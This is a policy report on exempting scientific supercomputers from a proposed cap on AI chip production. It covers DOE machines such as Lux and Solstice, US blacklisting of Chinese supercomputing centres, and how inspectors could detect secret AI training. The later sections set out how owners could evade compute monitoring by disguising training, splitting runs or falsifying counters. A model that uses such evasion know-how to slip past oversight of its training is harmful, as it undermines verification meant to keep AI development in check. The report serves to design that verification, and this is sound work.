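| Lux | Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AMD MI355Xs | Running |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430Xs | Delivery due in 2028, use in 2029 |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | Planned for 2026, apparently late |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs | Planned |

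Lux ranked 14th in the November 2026 TOP500 list, with 221 petaflop/s. That is about a sixth of Frontier's score, but Lux has roughly 10,200 H100-equivalents, two thirds of Frontier's AI capacity. OLCF allocates half of Lux's 3.5 million node-hours a year to the Genesis Mission and half to paying customers, who do not have to publish. AMD uses part of the customers' half for development and testing, and will also offer some of this time to its own public or private partners.

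The smallest purchase on Lux is 175,000 node-hours over six months. Each node has eight GPUs, so at 40 per cent utilisation this comes to about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the draft agreement's ceiling. OLCF's example of how to use this allocation is a series of jobs on 3,200 GPUs lasting 18 days in total, which would suit a training run very well.

Ownership of the chips is harder to establish. Bloomberg Government's *AMD’s AI Chips to Power Supercomputers at Energy Department Lab* (2025) describes the $1 billion for Lux and Discovery as combined public and private investment. In *Exclusive-US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), a Reuters report carried by The Star, a department official said that the companies would provide the machines and the capital, the department would host the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. OLCF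 calls AMD a co-investor and operates Lux on the department's behalf, but neither fact establishes who holds the title. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, understands that AMD buys time on Lux from Oak Ridge at roughly cost.

Lux and Discovery may also differ in who owns them. OLCF's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) presents Lux as the first of a new kind of partnership and Discovery as the result of competitive procurement, the way the department has normally bought its machines. An exemption based on ownership would cover Lux if the department held the title to its chips but not if AMD did, even though the users would be the same.

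Even less is settled about Argonne's machines, Equinox and Solstice. *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (Marshall, 2025) gave the first half of 2026 as the date for Equinox, but Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as in the planning stages in mid-2026. The news site gentic.news reported in May that Equinox was "being stood up" and that Solstice would use Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Argonne's account is probably more reliable. NVIDIA says that Solstice's funding model includes "industry investments and use cases". Lockwood finds it unclear who is paying for Solstice, where it will be located or what research it is for.

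Solstice would change the argument about breakout. With 100,000 B200s at 40 per cent utilisation, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 13 days. It could match Grok 4's training run, the largest in Epoch AI's estimates, in about two months, while El Capitan would need 11 months. An exemption that looked harmless when the department's largest machine was El Capitan or Aurora would look less harmless if it covered Solstice.

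### Sharing with companies, with and without a cap

Supporters of these programmes have a good case under present conditions. A small European firm that can't afford to buy a large cluster would otherwise have to rent one, probably from an American cloud company. If a GPU-hour costs $2 to rent, a full Fast Lane grant is worth $100,000, which could determine whether a start-up trains its own model. Governments also hope to depend less on foreign companies, although, as Stan points out, the gigafactories' chips would still be American.

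Company money can also get a laboratory its machine sooner. Oak Ridge announced Lux in October 2025 and had it running about a year later, while Discovery will not be in use until 2029. This comparison somewhat overstates the partnership's benefit, because Lux uses a chip AMD was already selling and Discovery needs one still in development.

Critics can object that the public is paying for private products. At the same price of $2, the largest EuroHPC grant is worth $4.8 million, and a small firm can get it free and keep the resulting model to itself. They can also object that companies take computing time from scientists. The published limits suggest the effect on Europe's existing machines is small so far, at 15 per cent of JUPITER or less. On Lux, half the time goes to paying users, but Oak Ridge might not have had the machine without AMD's investment. Researchers also receive computing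 from companies. Microsoft has promised Genesis Mission researchers $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits over three years.

A production cap would reverse the argument about cost. Today a laboratory that takes a company's money can buy more chips, so both sides may end up with more computing than they would have alone. Under a cap the total is fixed. If science had a quota of chips, any hours a laboratory sold to a company would come out of that quota, and the company's money could not replace them. Companies would also be much keener to invest, because an exempt laboratory might be one of the few places with chips to spare. The Lux arrangement would then be an obvious way around the cap, because a company could pay for a machine, have a laboratory host it as scientific, and use half of it.

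### Access rules as conditions of an exemption

The simplest way for negotiators to prevent this would be to exempt only machines on which no company owns or buys time. Horizon might qualify. Frontier and Aurora could qualify if they turned away proprietary customers. They could still admit companies that win INCITE awards, because those companies receive time for open research rather than buying it. Lux would have to stop selling time or count against the ordinary supply. The condition is fairly easy to check from contracts, but it would exclude harmless customers, such as an engine maker that wants to keep its combustion simulations secret from competitors.

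A milder condition would limit the share of time that companies may use, as EuroHPC does. This works on a small machine but not on a very large one. Thirty per cent of Solstice for a year would provide about 8.5 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the estimate for training Grok 4.

Limiting the size of each AI grant would deal with this better. On H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, about 7,000 GPU-hours reach the draft's approval threshold and 700,000 reach its ceiling. A centre could require outside approval for any AI grant above the threshold and still allow simulations of any size. The limit should be in FLOP, because an hour on one of Lux's GPUs allows two and a half times as much training as an hour on an H100. Centres would also have to pool their records, because a firm could otherwise win several grants, each below the limit, and continue training the same model from a checkpoint at the next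 centre.

A duty to publish would keep out firms that depend on secrecy and let outsiders examine the work afterwards, but it would not limit the size of a run. The Apertus team published its model, code and methods, and still went far over the draft's ceiling. Yearly renewal modelled on INCITE's could come too late to stop such a run, since El Capitan could pass the ceiling in 16 hours. It would be more useful for detecting a gradual increase in AI companies among a laboratory's users.

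All of these conditions depend on records of what users did, which access rules do not provide. EuroHPC's 30 per cent is a maximum, so companies could be using 2 per cent of the time or 29. A list of awards would show which teams won time and for what stated purpose, but a project can leave hours unused or run something other than what it proposed. INCITE also covers at most 60 per cent of the time on Frontier and Aurora, and the department grants the rest by other routes. Lux customers who pay to keep their results private would probably object to an inspector reading their job records. OLCF also plans to let Lux handle data covered by US arms-export rules, which would make it even harder to show those records to a foreign inspector.

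## US restrictions on Chinese supercomputing centres

Since 2015 the United States has put seven of China's national supercomputing centres on an export blacklist because it believes they support military work, in some cases on nuclear weapons. This is the longest record of a government judging that scientific computing centres also serve other purposes. In its published reasons, the United States cites civil and military users sharing the same centres but does not say how much of the computing is military. Despite the restrictions, the listed centre in Shenzhen acquired LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list.

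### The Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, maintains the blacklist, which is called the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed organisation with anything the US export regulations cover. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on the list. According to the bureau's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), they can add an organisation by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one, so any one department can keep a centre on the list.

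The officials need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. They do not have to publish those facts, and some of the information they use is classified. They also make mistakes. The 2015 notice removed a German entry, SATCO GmbH, after an unrelated company of the same name complained. The listed firm did not legally exist in Bremen, where the entry located it.

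The bureau doesn't warn organisations before listing them, because they could use the time to stock up or invent new aliases. A treaty body that wanted to remove a laboratory's machines from an exemption list would also have to choose between giving the laboratory fair warning and acting before it could prepare.

### The listings from 2015 to 2021

| Year | Organisations added | Policy on licence applications |
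|---|---|---|
| 2015 | National University of Defense Technology (NUDT); centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | Case by case |
| 2019 | Sugon, a supercomputer maker; three chip companies linked to it; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Presumption of denial |
| 2021 | Centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou; the chip companies Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics; a chip design centre in Shanghai | Presumption of denial |

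NUDT, a military university, had used American processors and circuit boards to build two supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, for the centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in 2015 that the machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", but gave no further detail. It said it would judge each application for a licence to export to NUDT or the centres on its merits, whereas it applied a presumption of denial to seven people and businesses in Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates that it listed the same day for supporting a terrorist group.

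The Bureau of Industry and Security gave more specific reasons four years later, in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019). It said that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military uses and users of its computers, and that a research institute of the Chinese army's general staff owned the Wuxi Jiangnan institute. These two and NUDT were leading China's work on exascale machines. The bureau listed the three chip companies because of who owned them and did not accuse them of doing military work themselves.

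NUDT had meanwhile kept buying under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, from four addresses that were not on the list. "Guofang Keji" means "defence science and technology", so the name did little to hide the buyer's identity, but an exporter who searched the list for that name would not have found it. The bureau added the alias and the addresses, and stopped reviewing licence applications for exports to NUDT case by case.

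The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) covers all seven new entries in one sentence, which alleges activities that support China's military actors, its military modernisation "and/or its weapons of mass destruction (WMD) programs". Because of the "and/or", a reader cannot tell whether the Shenzhen centre was involved with nuclear weapons or had only supported the military in some other way, such as by selling computing time to an army hospital.

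The Washington Post published the best-known public evidence of weapons work the same week. Citing former US officials and Western analysts, it reported that a supercomputer with Phytium's chips was simulating the heat and drag on hypersonic missiles at a military research centre in south-west China. The allegation concerns Phytium's customers, and the machine was not at any of the four centres listed that week.

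Later additions have concentrated on suppliers. In March 2025, for example, the bureau listed subsidiaries of Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, for helping develop supercomputers for the military.

### Civil and military work at one centre

Together, the notices make it very likely that the centres have both military and civilian uses. NUDT belongs to the military and built machines for centres that also have civilian roles. The Guangzhou centre's listed address is at Sun Yat-Sen University, and one of the Zhengzhou centre's addresses is a room in a university's institute of drug research. In 2022 the bureau wrote that the types of facilities found at listed organisations help to design stealth technology, space planes, hypersonic missiles and nuclear weapons.

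None of the notices gives node-hours, shares of machine time or the names of military projects, so a centre that spent 2 per cent of its time on warheads would be listed in the same way as one that spent 90 per cent. The notices of 2015, 2019 and 2021 do not mention AI training and therefore provide no evidence about whether a listed centre has trained a frontier model.

El Capitan would also fail the test the US applied to the TianHe machines, since its declared purpose is simulating nuclear weapons. China could list Lawrence Livermore, which operates it, on the same grounds, although Livermore is openly a weapons laboratory and the Guangzhou centre is on a university campus. But a production cap is meant to prevent frontier AI training, and warhead simulation is not training in either country.

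An exemption limited to civilian science would exclude El Capitan and, if the American allegations are right, several of the Chinese centres. Negotiators could instead ignore military purpose and exempt any machine that doesn't train AI. That would treat both countries alike, although someone would still have to inspect classified machines.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security used Sugon's own public statements about military customers as evidence against it. If regulators under a cap used the same kind of evidence to deny laboratories chips, laboratories would stop disclosing military work.

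### The supercomputer rule of 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped relying on lists alone. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced a rule that applies to any supercomputer in China, whoever owns it. Exporters need a licence to supply a wide range of chips and computers if they know, or are aware of a high probability, that the items will go into such a machine.

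The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a supercomputer as a system that meets a speed test within a limited space:

- a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflop/s (10^17 operations a second) in double precision, or 200 petaflop/s in single precision, which uses 32-bit numbers
- within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less

The volume equals that of 400 racks, each 4 feet by 4 feet and 6.5 feet high. It can include the gaps between racks and span several floors. Its purpose is presumably to distinguish one tightly connected machine from thousands of ordinary servers scattered around a large site.

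The rule's limit is a tenth of exascale, although Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, told exporters that it covered "exascale supercomputers". About 1,500 H100s, each performing 67 trillion double-precision operations a second, would reach the limit.

The rule has no exception for science. A weather service that wanted American chips for a machine above the limit would face the same presumption of denial as a missile designer, unless its headquarters were in the United States or an allied country. The rule covers operation, maintenance and repair as well as construction, and the usual exception for replacement parts does not apply. The bureau's note to the definition describes supercomputers as machines for scientific and engineering work, so the bureau knew the rule would affect scientists and engineers.

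The Bureau of Industry and Security had also restricted what Americans may do to help China make advanced chips, and one commenter feared that this might cover teaching Chinese students. In response, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) clarified that the restriction does not apply to published information or the results of fundamental research. The supercomputing centres' hardware is still subject to export controls.

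In the same October 2022 package, the bureau tightened the restrictions on 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including all seven centres. Many supercomputer parts use American technology but are made in factories elsewhere. Under the new terms, a foreign factory that uses certain American software or equipment also needs a licence to supply these organisations. A production cap would similarly have to apply to foreign factories, because few of the world's AI accelerators are made in American ones.

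### Company AI clusters under the same rule

The definition of a supercomputer doesn't depend on what the machine is used for, so a company's AI cluster can meet it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, made this argument in April 2025 about the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the export limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion.

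IFP counted each H20 at 74 trillion single-precision operations a second, so about 2,700 chips would reach 200 petaflop/s. It estimated that these would fill 85 racks and take up about 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles, well under the volume limit. To stay within the law, the three companies would have had to split their order among at least 494 separate clusters. Companies usually prefer one large cluster to many small ones, so IFP concluded that some of the chips would probably go into illegal supercomputers, though it acknowledged that in theory none would have to.

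The figure of 74 trillion is disputable because it is the H20's speed in TF32, an Nvidia format that keeps only about three decimal digits, as 16-bit numbers do. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the chip does 44 trillion operations a second, so a cluster would need about 4,500 of them to reach the limit. IFP's main conclusion still holds, because that cluster would fit within the volume, at roughly 26,000 cubic feet, and the order would still have to be split between nearly 300 sites.

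Its claim about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek is less certain. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. In TF32 that cluster would reach about 1,000 petaflop/s, five times the limit. If the H800's ordinary 32-bit speed is the same as the H100's, 67 trillion operations a second, the cluster would reach only 137 petaflop/s and be legal.

The choice of format matters even more for newer chips. Reaching the double-precision limit would take 77,000 of Nvidia's B300s, but reaching the single-precision limit would take only about 160 if TF32 counts. A treaty that sets a speed limit should specify the number format as well as the number of bits.

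IFP's evidence against Tencent is circumstantial. Tencent's published code mentions H20s in connection with Hunyuan-Large, a language model that reportedly took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Training it on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken between four and nine months, while DeepSeek needed less than two months for a model of similar size. Tencent may have been slower than DeepSeek. It may also have used other chips for most of the work, since the instructions that mention H20s cover only the final stage of training.

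Shortly after IFP published its argument, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it H20 exports broke the supercomputer rule. But within months, in August 2025, the government began to license H20 sales. A rule's definition of a supercomputer can therefore cover AI clusters without keeping chips from them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security does not seem to have foreseen how many AI clusters would meet its definition of a supercomputer. It expected the supercomputer and chip factory restrictions together to bring only five extra licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for its new restrictions on advanced chips. By 2023 its concerns had moved towards AI, and it justified the controls partly by the danger that frontier AI models could improve weapons and military planning. It extended the end-use restrictions to Chinese companies' operations abroad, after reports that they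 were using foreign subsidiaries to buy chips and run data centres outside China. It also began to count a chip's performance relative to its area, to stop buyers from getting around the limits by combining many small chips.

### China's response

In October 2022, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to hold back Chinese companies. That December, China challenged the controls at the World Trade Organization. China's more important response was to build supercomputers without American processors.

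Some of that work began before the listings. Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese-designed processors at the Wuxi centre, became the world's fastest supercomputer in June 2016. Designing a processor takes years, so the February 2015 listing can hardly have prompted the design. The restrictions had a clearer effect on TianHe-2. After the US government refused to let Intel supply chips for an upgrade, NUDT replaced the machine's Intel coprocessors with its own.

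The centres also became more secretive, and for several years they submitted hardly any new machines to the TOP500. The US listings gave them a reason, since a TOP500 entry identifies suppliers that Washington could list next. But China was also developing its own chip industry for reasons unrelated to supercomputers, and no one can say how far that industry would have developed without the restrictions.

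Some of the secrecy ended in June 2026, when LineShine appeared in the TOP500 ranking. TOP500 gives its builder as the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, which the Bureau of Industry and Security had listed in 2021 as another name for the Shenzhen supercomputing centre. LineShine was the first Chinese machine to lead the ranking since 2017, and it kept first place in November, 蔺 (2026) reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*.

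The machine also leads HPCG, the benchmark modelled on real simulations, with 22.0 petaflop/s to El Capitan's 17.4. This could give laboratories facing a cap on accelerators some reassurance, because a centre that could not legally buy American accelerators now has the fastest ranked computer for simulation. But China had to design its own processor, and the machine draws 42.2 megawatts.

### A processor outside the definition

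LineShine has 13,789,440 cores in 45,360 processors of 304 cores each. The number of processors is nearly the same as the number of accelerators in El Capitan. LineShine's theoretical peak is 2.736 exaflop/s, so each processor can do about 60 trillion double-precision operations a second, close to the H100's 67 trillion.

Each core runs at 1.55 billion cycles a second, so it must do

60.3 × 10^12 / (304 × 1.55 × 10^9) = 128 operations per cycle

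Many server CPU cores manage 32. The LX2 processor probably has very wide arithmetic units or small matrix units inside each core. It is a CPU because it runs the operating system and needs no separate accelerator, but it does arithmetic as fast as a GPU.

LineShine's capacity for AI is smaller but still substantial. It scored 7.92 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark, which is only 3.6 times its ordinary HPL score, compared with about nine times for El Capitan. If LineShine used 16-bit arithmetic for most of the test, its peak 16-bit speed must be at least 7.92 exaflop/s, or about 8,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be about 11,000 if the LX2 does 16-bit operations four times as fast as 64-bit ones, as it would if the same circuits handled four 16-bit numbers in place of one 64-bit number.

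That is roughly a quarter of El Capitan's AI capacity and about 0.03 per cent of the world's. It is at least 500 times the size of the largest cluster that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would leave unmonitored. If LineShine trained at half its HPL-MxP speed, the rate assumed earlier, it would reach 10^26 FLOP in nearly ten months, but no published test shows that it could train that fast.

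A cap that counted only GPUs and similar accelerators would allow any number of LX2s. A factory that made a million of them would add around 240,000 H100-equivalents, the capacity of more than five El Capitans, without using its quota. This would be an expensive way to get AI capacity while better chips were on sale, but a cap would make those chips scarce.

Defining AI chips by speed would work better, though the current American threshold might still not cover the LX2. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security set its main limit at a "total processing performance" of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. The LX2 reaches about 3,860 in double precision (60.3 × 64), while an H100 reaches 15,824 in 16-bit arithmetic. The rule on performance relative to chip area might cover the LX2, depending on the chip's size.

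Negotiators could lower the threshold to cover the LX2, but that would also restrict more ordinary graphics chips and the CPUs that weather centres would be counting on to replace accelerators. A limit on whole machines avoids this problem because it applies whether the processors are CPUs or GPUs. LineShine has 27 times the double-precision speed permitted under the American definition of a supercomputer. But inspectors can apply that test only after the machine has been assembled, when the factory has already made the chips.

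## Tests of monitoring scientific machines for forbidden training

A supercomputing centre already records enough to catch most users who secretly train a large model on its machine. Catching a government that owns the machine and falsifies the records is much harder, and nobody has shown that inspectors could do it. In recent tests, software using only a chip's power draw or activity counters distinguished AI training from other work about 97 or 98 per cent of the time, but the tests used at most eight GPUs at once and included few real scientific programs.

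### What centres already record

A scheduler needs each job's user, project, node count and duration to run the job and charge it to an allocation. It also receives the job script, a short file that specifies which program to run. Many centres collect hardware measurements too, mainly to find faults and wasted time. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) presents such logs from a cluster at MIT, including each job's CPU, GPU and memory use, file system activity, and physical monitoring data for the machine.

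An inspector could combine these records. A user can give a training program any name in the job script, but the GPU counters and the traffic between nodes would still look like training.

However, centres do not always notice new kinds of use. Lockwood (2026), in *SC'26 recap*, reports that many were surprised when users began running AI coding agents, programs that write and run code on their own. A Harvard team that looked for agents could distinguish them from people by sampling the programs on shared login nodes five times a second. Agents called file utilities 49 times as often as people did.

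### A check, step by step

Suppose a materials group receives 500,000 GPU-hours on Alps, whose chips each count as one H100.

1. The group declares its programs and whether any job will train a model. For training above 10^22 FLOP, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would require approval first. Scher and colleagues would also let inspectors request saved copies of the model during the run and order a pause.
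2. The centre sets a budget. At full speed, 500,000 GPU-hours would allow 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, well above the draft's ceiling. The group therefore needs a separate, much smaller budget for training, in FLOP.
3. The scheduler flags large jobs. Even with no idle time, an H100 needs about 2,800 hours to perform 10^22 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or 1,400 hours in 8-bit. A job of less than 1,400 GPU-hours cannot reach the approval threshold by itself.
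4. An inspector examines the code and saved states of flagged jobs. A climate model saves temperatures and winds so that it can restart after an interruption, while a training program saves parameters. The inspector can also re-run a short stretch from one saved state and check that it leads to the next.
5. The centre links jobs that continue one another. Twenty jobs of 1,000 GPU-hours would all escape the flag, but together they could perform 7 × 10^22 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. File system logs can reveal that one job read a model another had saved. Different centres could compare hashes, which are short fingerprints of files, without exchanging the models themselves.
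6. An auditor compares the total GPU-hours in the records with the machine's electricity use, to find work that the records leave out.

The training run for the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 would have been easy to flag. Its 1.5 million GPU-hours were split into 101 pieces, which averaged about ten times the size that triggers a flag.

Steps 1 to 5 rely on the centre's own records, so they work best against a user who deceives the centre. A dishonest centre can alter those records, so inspectors would then need measurements from equipment the centre does not control.

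### Auditing the total

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe several ways to do the audit. In one, the auditor counts the hours in which chips were active and calculates how many of them the declared training explains:

hours explained = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × best realistic utilisation)

If an auditor assumes good utilisation, an owner can't declare a slow run and use the spare time for something else. But the assumption makes honest inefficiency look suspicious. Training the French model Lucie took 574,564 GPU-hours at about 5 per cent utilisation. An auditor who assumed 50 per cent would conclude that the run accounted for only about 56,000 of those hours. At 40 per cent utilisation, the remaining 518,000 would be enough for another 7 × 10^23 FLOP, seven times the size of the run. Baker and colleagues suggest helping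 honest owners to run more efficiently, though they acknowledge that this would transfer technology.

The formula is even less useful for simulations. On HPCG, the benchmark that imitates real simulations, El Capitan reaches only 0.6 per cent of its peak, so the formula would account for almost none of the hours such a job took. The auditor would have to run part of the simulation and time it.

Power use also does not establish whether a machine is running forbidden training, because the same chip draws different amounts of power for different work. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites tests in which H100 servers peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training, 18 per cent below their rated power. Their power draw also changed with the amount of data they processed at once.

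These errors matter because the draft's ceiling is low compared with what a large machine can do. Alps provides about 7.7 million GPU-hours a month. If an audit missed 4 per cent of them, the owner could use those hours to reach 10^24 FLOP within three months at 40 per cent utilisation. Baker and colleagues recommend this kind of audit mainly where a small amount of undeclared computing is not a major concern.

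### Recognising training from power and counters

Monitors can instead look at how a chip behaves from moment to moment. Three teams have published detailed tests of this: Tang, Chen and colleagues in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022); Rahman and Tajdari in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026); and Gargiulo and Kulp in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026).

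| Test | Signal | Data | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | GPU counters over 60 seconds | 3,430 jobs | 26 neural network designs | 93% at best |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU counters, read once a second | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | Training or not training | 98.2% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Electric current over five seconds | 930 recordings on one H200 | Training, running a finished model, or non-AI work | 97% |

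All three got their best results, or close to them, with random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees.

The MIT result is the least relevant to a cap, although it comes from a working scientific cluster. Every labelled job was deep learning, so the test shows that software can tell one neural network from another, but not whether it would misclassify a climate model as a neural network. Accuracy fell to about 83 per cent when the software had data from only the first minute of a job, probably because many programs begin by loading data in similar ways. Many jobs also used several GPUs, and each GPU counted as a separate example, so some test examples may have closely resembled the training ones.

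Rahman and Tajdari's software tries to detect whether a GPU is training a model, as an inspector would need to do. It missed about 1 per cent of ordinary training and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of other work. However, only 65 of the runs were scientific computing, including standard calculations such as Fourier transforms, and the average run lasted less than three minutes. A real climate program alternates between many kinds of calculation and may run for weeks.

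In the same study, Rahman and Tajdari also disguised training in 20 ways over five rounds, retraining the software after each round. The software caught between 43 and 87 per cent of training hidden by unfamiliar disguises that were designed by someone who knew how it worked. For disguised training on several GPUs, which is more relevant to large models, it caught at least 99.6 per cent.

Training is hard to disguise because it takes about three times as much computation as running a finished model on the same text. An owner can spread out the extra work but cannot avoid it. The result depends on accurate counters, though, and an owner who controls the software could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that chipmakers will provide tamper-resistant counters and signed readings.

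Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that problem by clamping a sensor around the GPU's power cables. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power when the program updated the model's parameters. They tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. Their software caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, even when it had not seen that disguise before. It caught the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time, or at least 98 per cent with an added rule for detecting the drop in power.

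A five-second recording may be too short for a large training run. The Apertus run processed about 3 million tokens a second on 4,096 chips. At that pace, a run with 16 million tokens per iteration would update its parameters every 5.4 seconds, so the recording could fall between two updates. A longer recording would solve this, but it still needs to be tested on a large machine.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for training's regular rhythm in the power use of a whole site rather than a single chip. It uses simulated power data for a site running one large AI job over a background of smaller ones. At a scientific centre, the background would be mostly simulations, which also repeat the same cycle at every time step. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares an H200's current with what its owner says it is running, which is closer to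 what an inspector would do.

Scientific software is also becoming harder to classify. *Minos* (2026), a study of GPU programs on scientific clusters, notes that some molecular dynamics programs now include machine learning. It also finds that grouping programs by their performance counters does not correctly group them by power use, so a test that works with one signal may not work with the other. All three experiments in the table used Nvidia GPUs, while El Capitan and Frontier use AMD chips and Aurora uses Intel's, so inspectors would need new tests on those machines.

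### False alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose scientific centres run a million jobs a year, of which ten are forbidden training runs. A detector that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. At the 3 per cent rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured, there would be about 30,000 false alarms.

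Ignoring jobs that are too small to matter greatly reduces false alarms. If only 10,000 jobs remain, the same 1 per cent error rate gives 100 false alarms. About one alarm in 11 is then real, and inspectors could examine the code behind every alarm.

A machine's capacity limits how many large jobs it can run, and so how many false alarms those jobs can cause. El Capitan's accelerators provide about 390 million hours a year, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes at least 283,000 of them in 16-bit arithmetic, so the machine can fit at most about 1,400 such runs a year. At a 1 per cent error rate, they would cause no more than 14 false alarms. For runs of 10^22 FLOP, the maximum is about 1,400 false alarms a year. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double these limits. Inspectors would have to link related jobs, since otherwise a user could divide a large run into pieces that inspectors ignore.

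The error rate in published tests also differs somewhat from the rate an inspector would face, because an inspector would judge whole jobs. Rahman and Tajdari classified 30-second stretches, and a 48-hour job contains 5,760 of them. A 3 per cent error rate would wrongly flag more than 170 stretches in an honest job, so inspectors should act only when most of a job looks like training. This removes random errors, but it does not help with a scientific program that resembles training throughout, such as a simulation that emulates double precision with 8-bit matrix products. Inspectors could examine such a program once and recognise it afterwards.

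### Checking an owner who may be lying

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a system for catching forbidden training even when a government owns the chips. Each chip would occasionally save a hash of the part of the model in its memory, at random times. The owner would keep a record of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate models. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their hashes and re-run parts of the recorded training to check that it produced those hashes. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that an owner could not train on undeclared ones.

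Inspectors would need to examine only a sample. If a fraction f of the chips holds evidence of a forbidden run, and inspectors examine s chips, then

chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − f)^s

On Shavit's assumptions, a run on El Capitan that reached twice the draft's ceiling would need at least 386 chips to do the half above the ceiling in 30 days, and about 95 per cent of those chips would save a hash in that time. f would then be about 0.8 per cent, so inspectors would need to examine roughly 280 of the machine's 44,544 accelerators a month for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. Spreading the run over more chips would leave evidence on more of them.

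But Shavit writes that there is "no straightforward way" to tell whether a chip is training a neural network or doing something unrelated, such as climate modelling. Until there is, some chips would have to run without the monitoring software, and scientific machines would be obvious candidates. The experiments of 2026 only partly solve this problem, because they have not covered large simulations. Shavit also suggests that every chip could save its memory and code so that inspectors could work out later what it had been running. A weather centre might accept that, but a weapons laboratory would have to store secret material for foreign inspectors to examine.

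Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that an owner who defeats one may still be caught by another. They drew on interviews with 18 experts.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and data each chip used | Serious security problems; may require new chips |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not fit the declared job | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
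| Power and other sensors | Computing that declared jobs do not explain | Can fit existing chips, but methods are unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff choose to report | Could start soon; depends on staff loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in the owner's account | Could start soon; depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret orders | Already in use; effectiveness unclear |

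Baker and colleagues expect that owners will be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They treat recognizing workloads from power or counters as a supplement, because it is too coarse to establish compliance by itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the vast majority of approaches still need years of research. Scher and colleagues think two to five years is the most relevant estimate for secure on-chip monitoring features, and they would keep inspectors on site until those features are ready.

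People may be a better source of evidence at an open scientific centre than at an AI company. Hundreds of outside users share a scientific machine, and they would notice if much of it became unavailable for weeks. They might not know why, but their complaints would give inspectors a reason to visit. Fewer people at the centre would know about the secret run itself, since Apertus had a core team of 17 and several dozen other contributors, while OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4.

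For ordinary simulations, inspectors could often avoid these elaborate methods. Baker and colleagues suggest running non-AI work on CPUs, or letting inspectors see the work when it is not sensitive. For example, a climate group that already publishes its code loses little by showing it to an inspector.

### Large AI models for science

The hardest case for monitoring is a large model built for science. A laboratory might train a 70-billion-parameter model on protein sequences, chemical formulas and research papers, using the same network design and software as a general language model. The power use, hardware counter readings and code would look the same for both models, so an inspector would have to examine the training data to tell them apart.

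Under the Institute's draft, the difference would matter only for an exemption, because the ceiling otherwise applies to every kind of AI. It would matter much more under an agreement that let laboratories train scientific models of any size.

Baker and colleagues list several checks on training data. Inspectors could compare token frequencies with those expected of protein sequences, or trace a random sample to public databases. They could also measure how well an existing language model predicts the data, since it should predict ordinary prose much better than proteins. A small random sample can reveal undeclared material. If 1 per cent of the documents are novels, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

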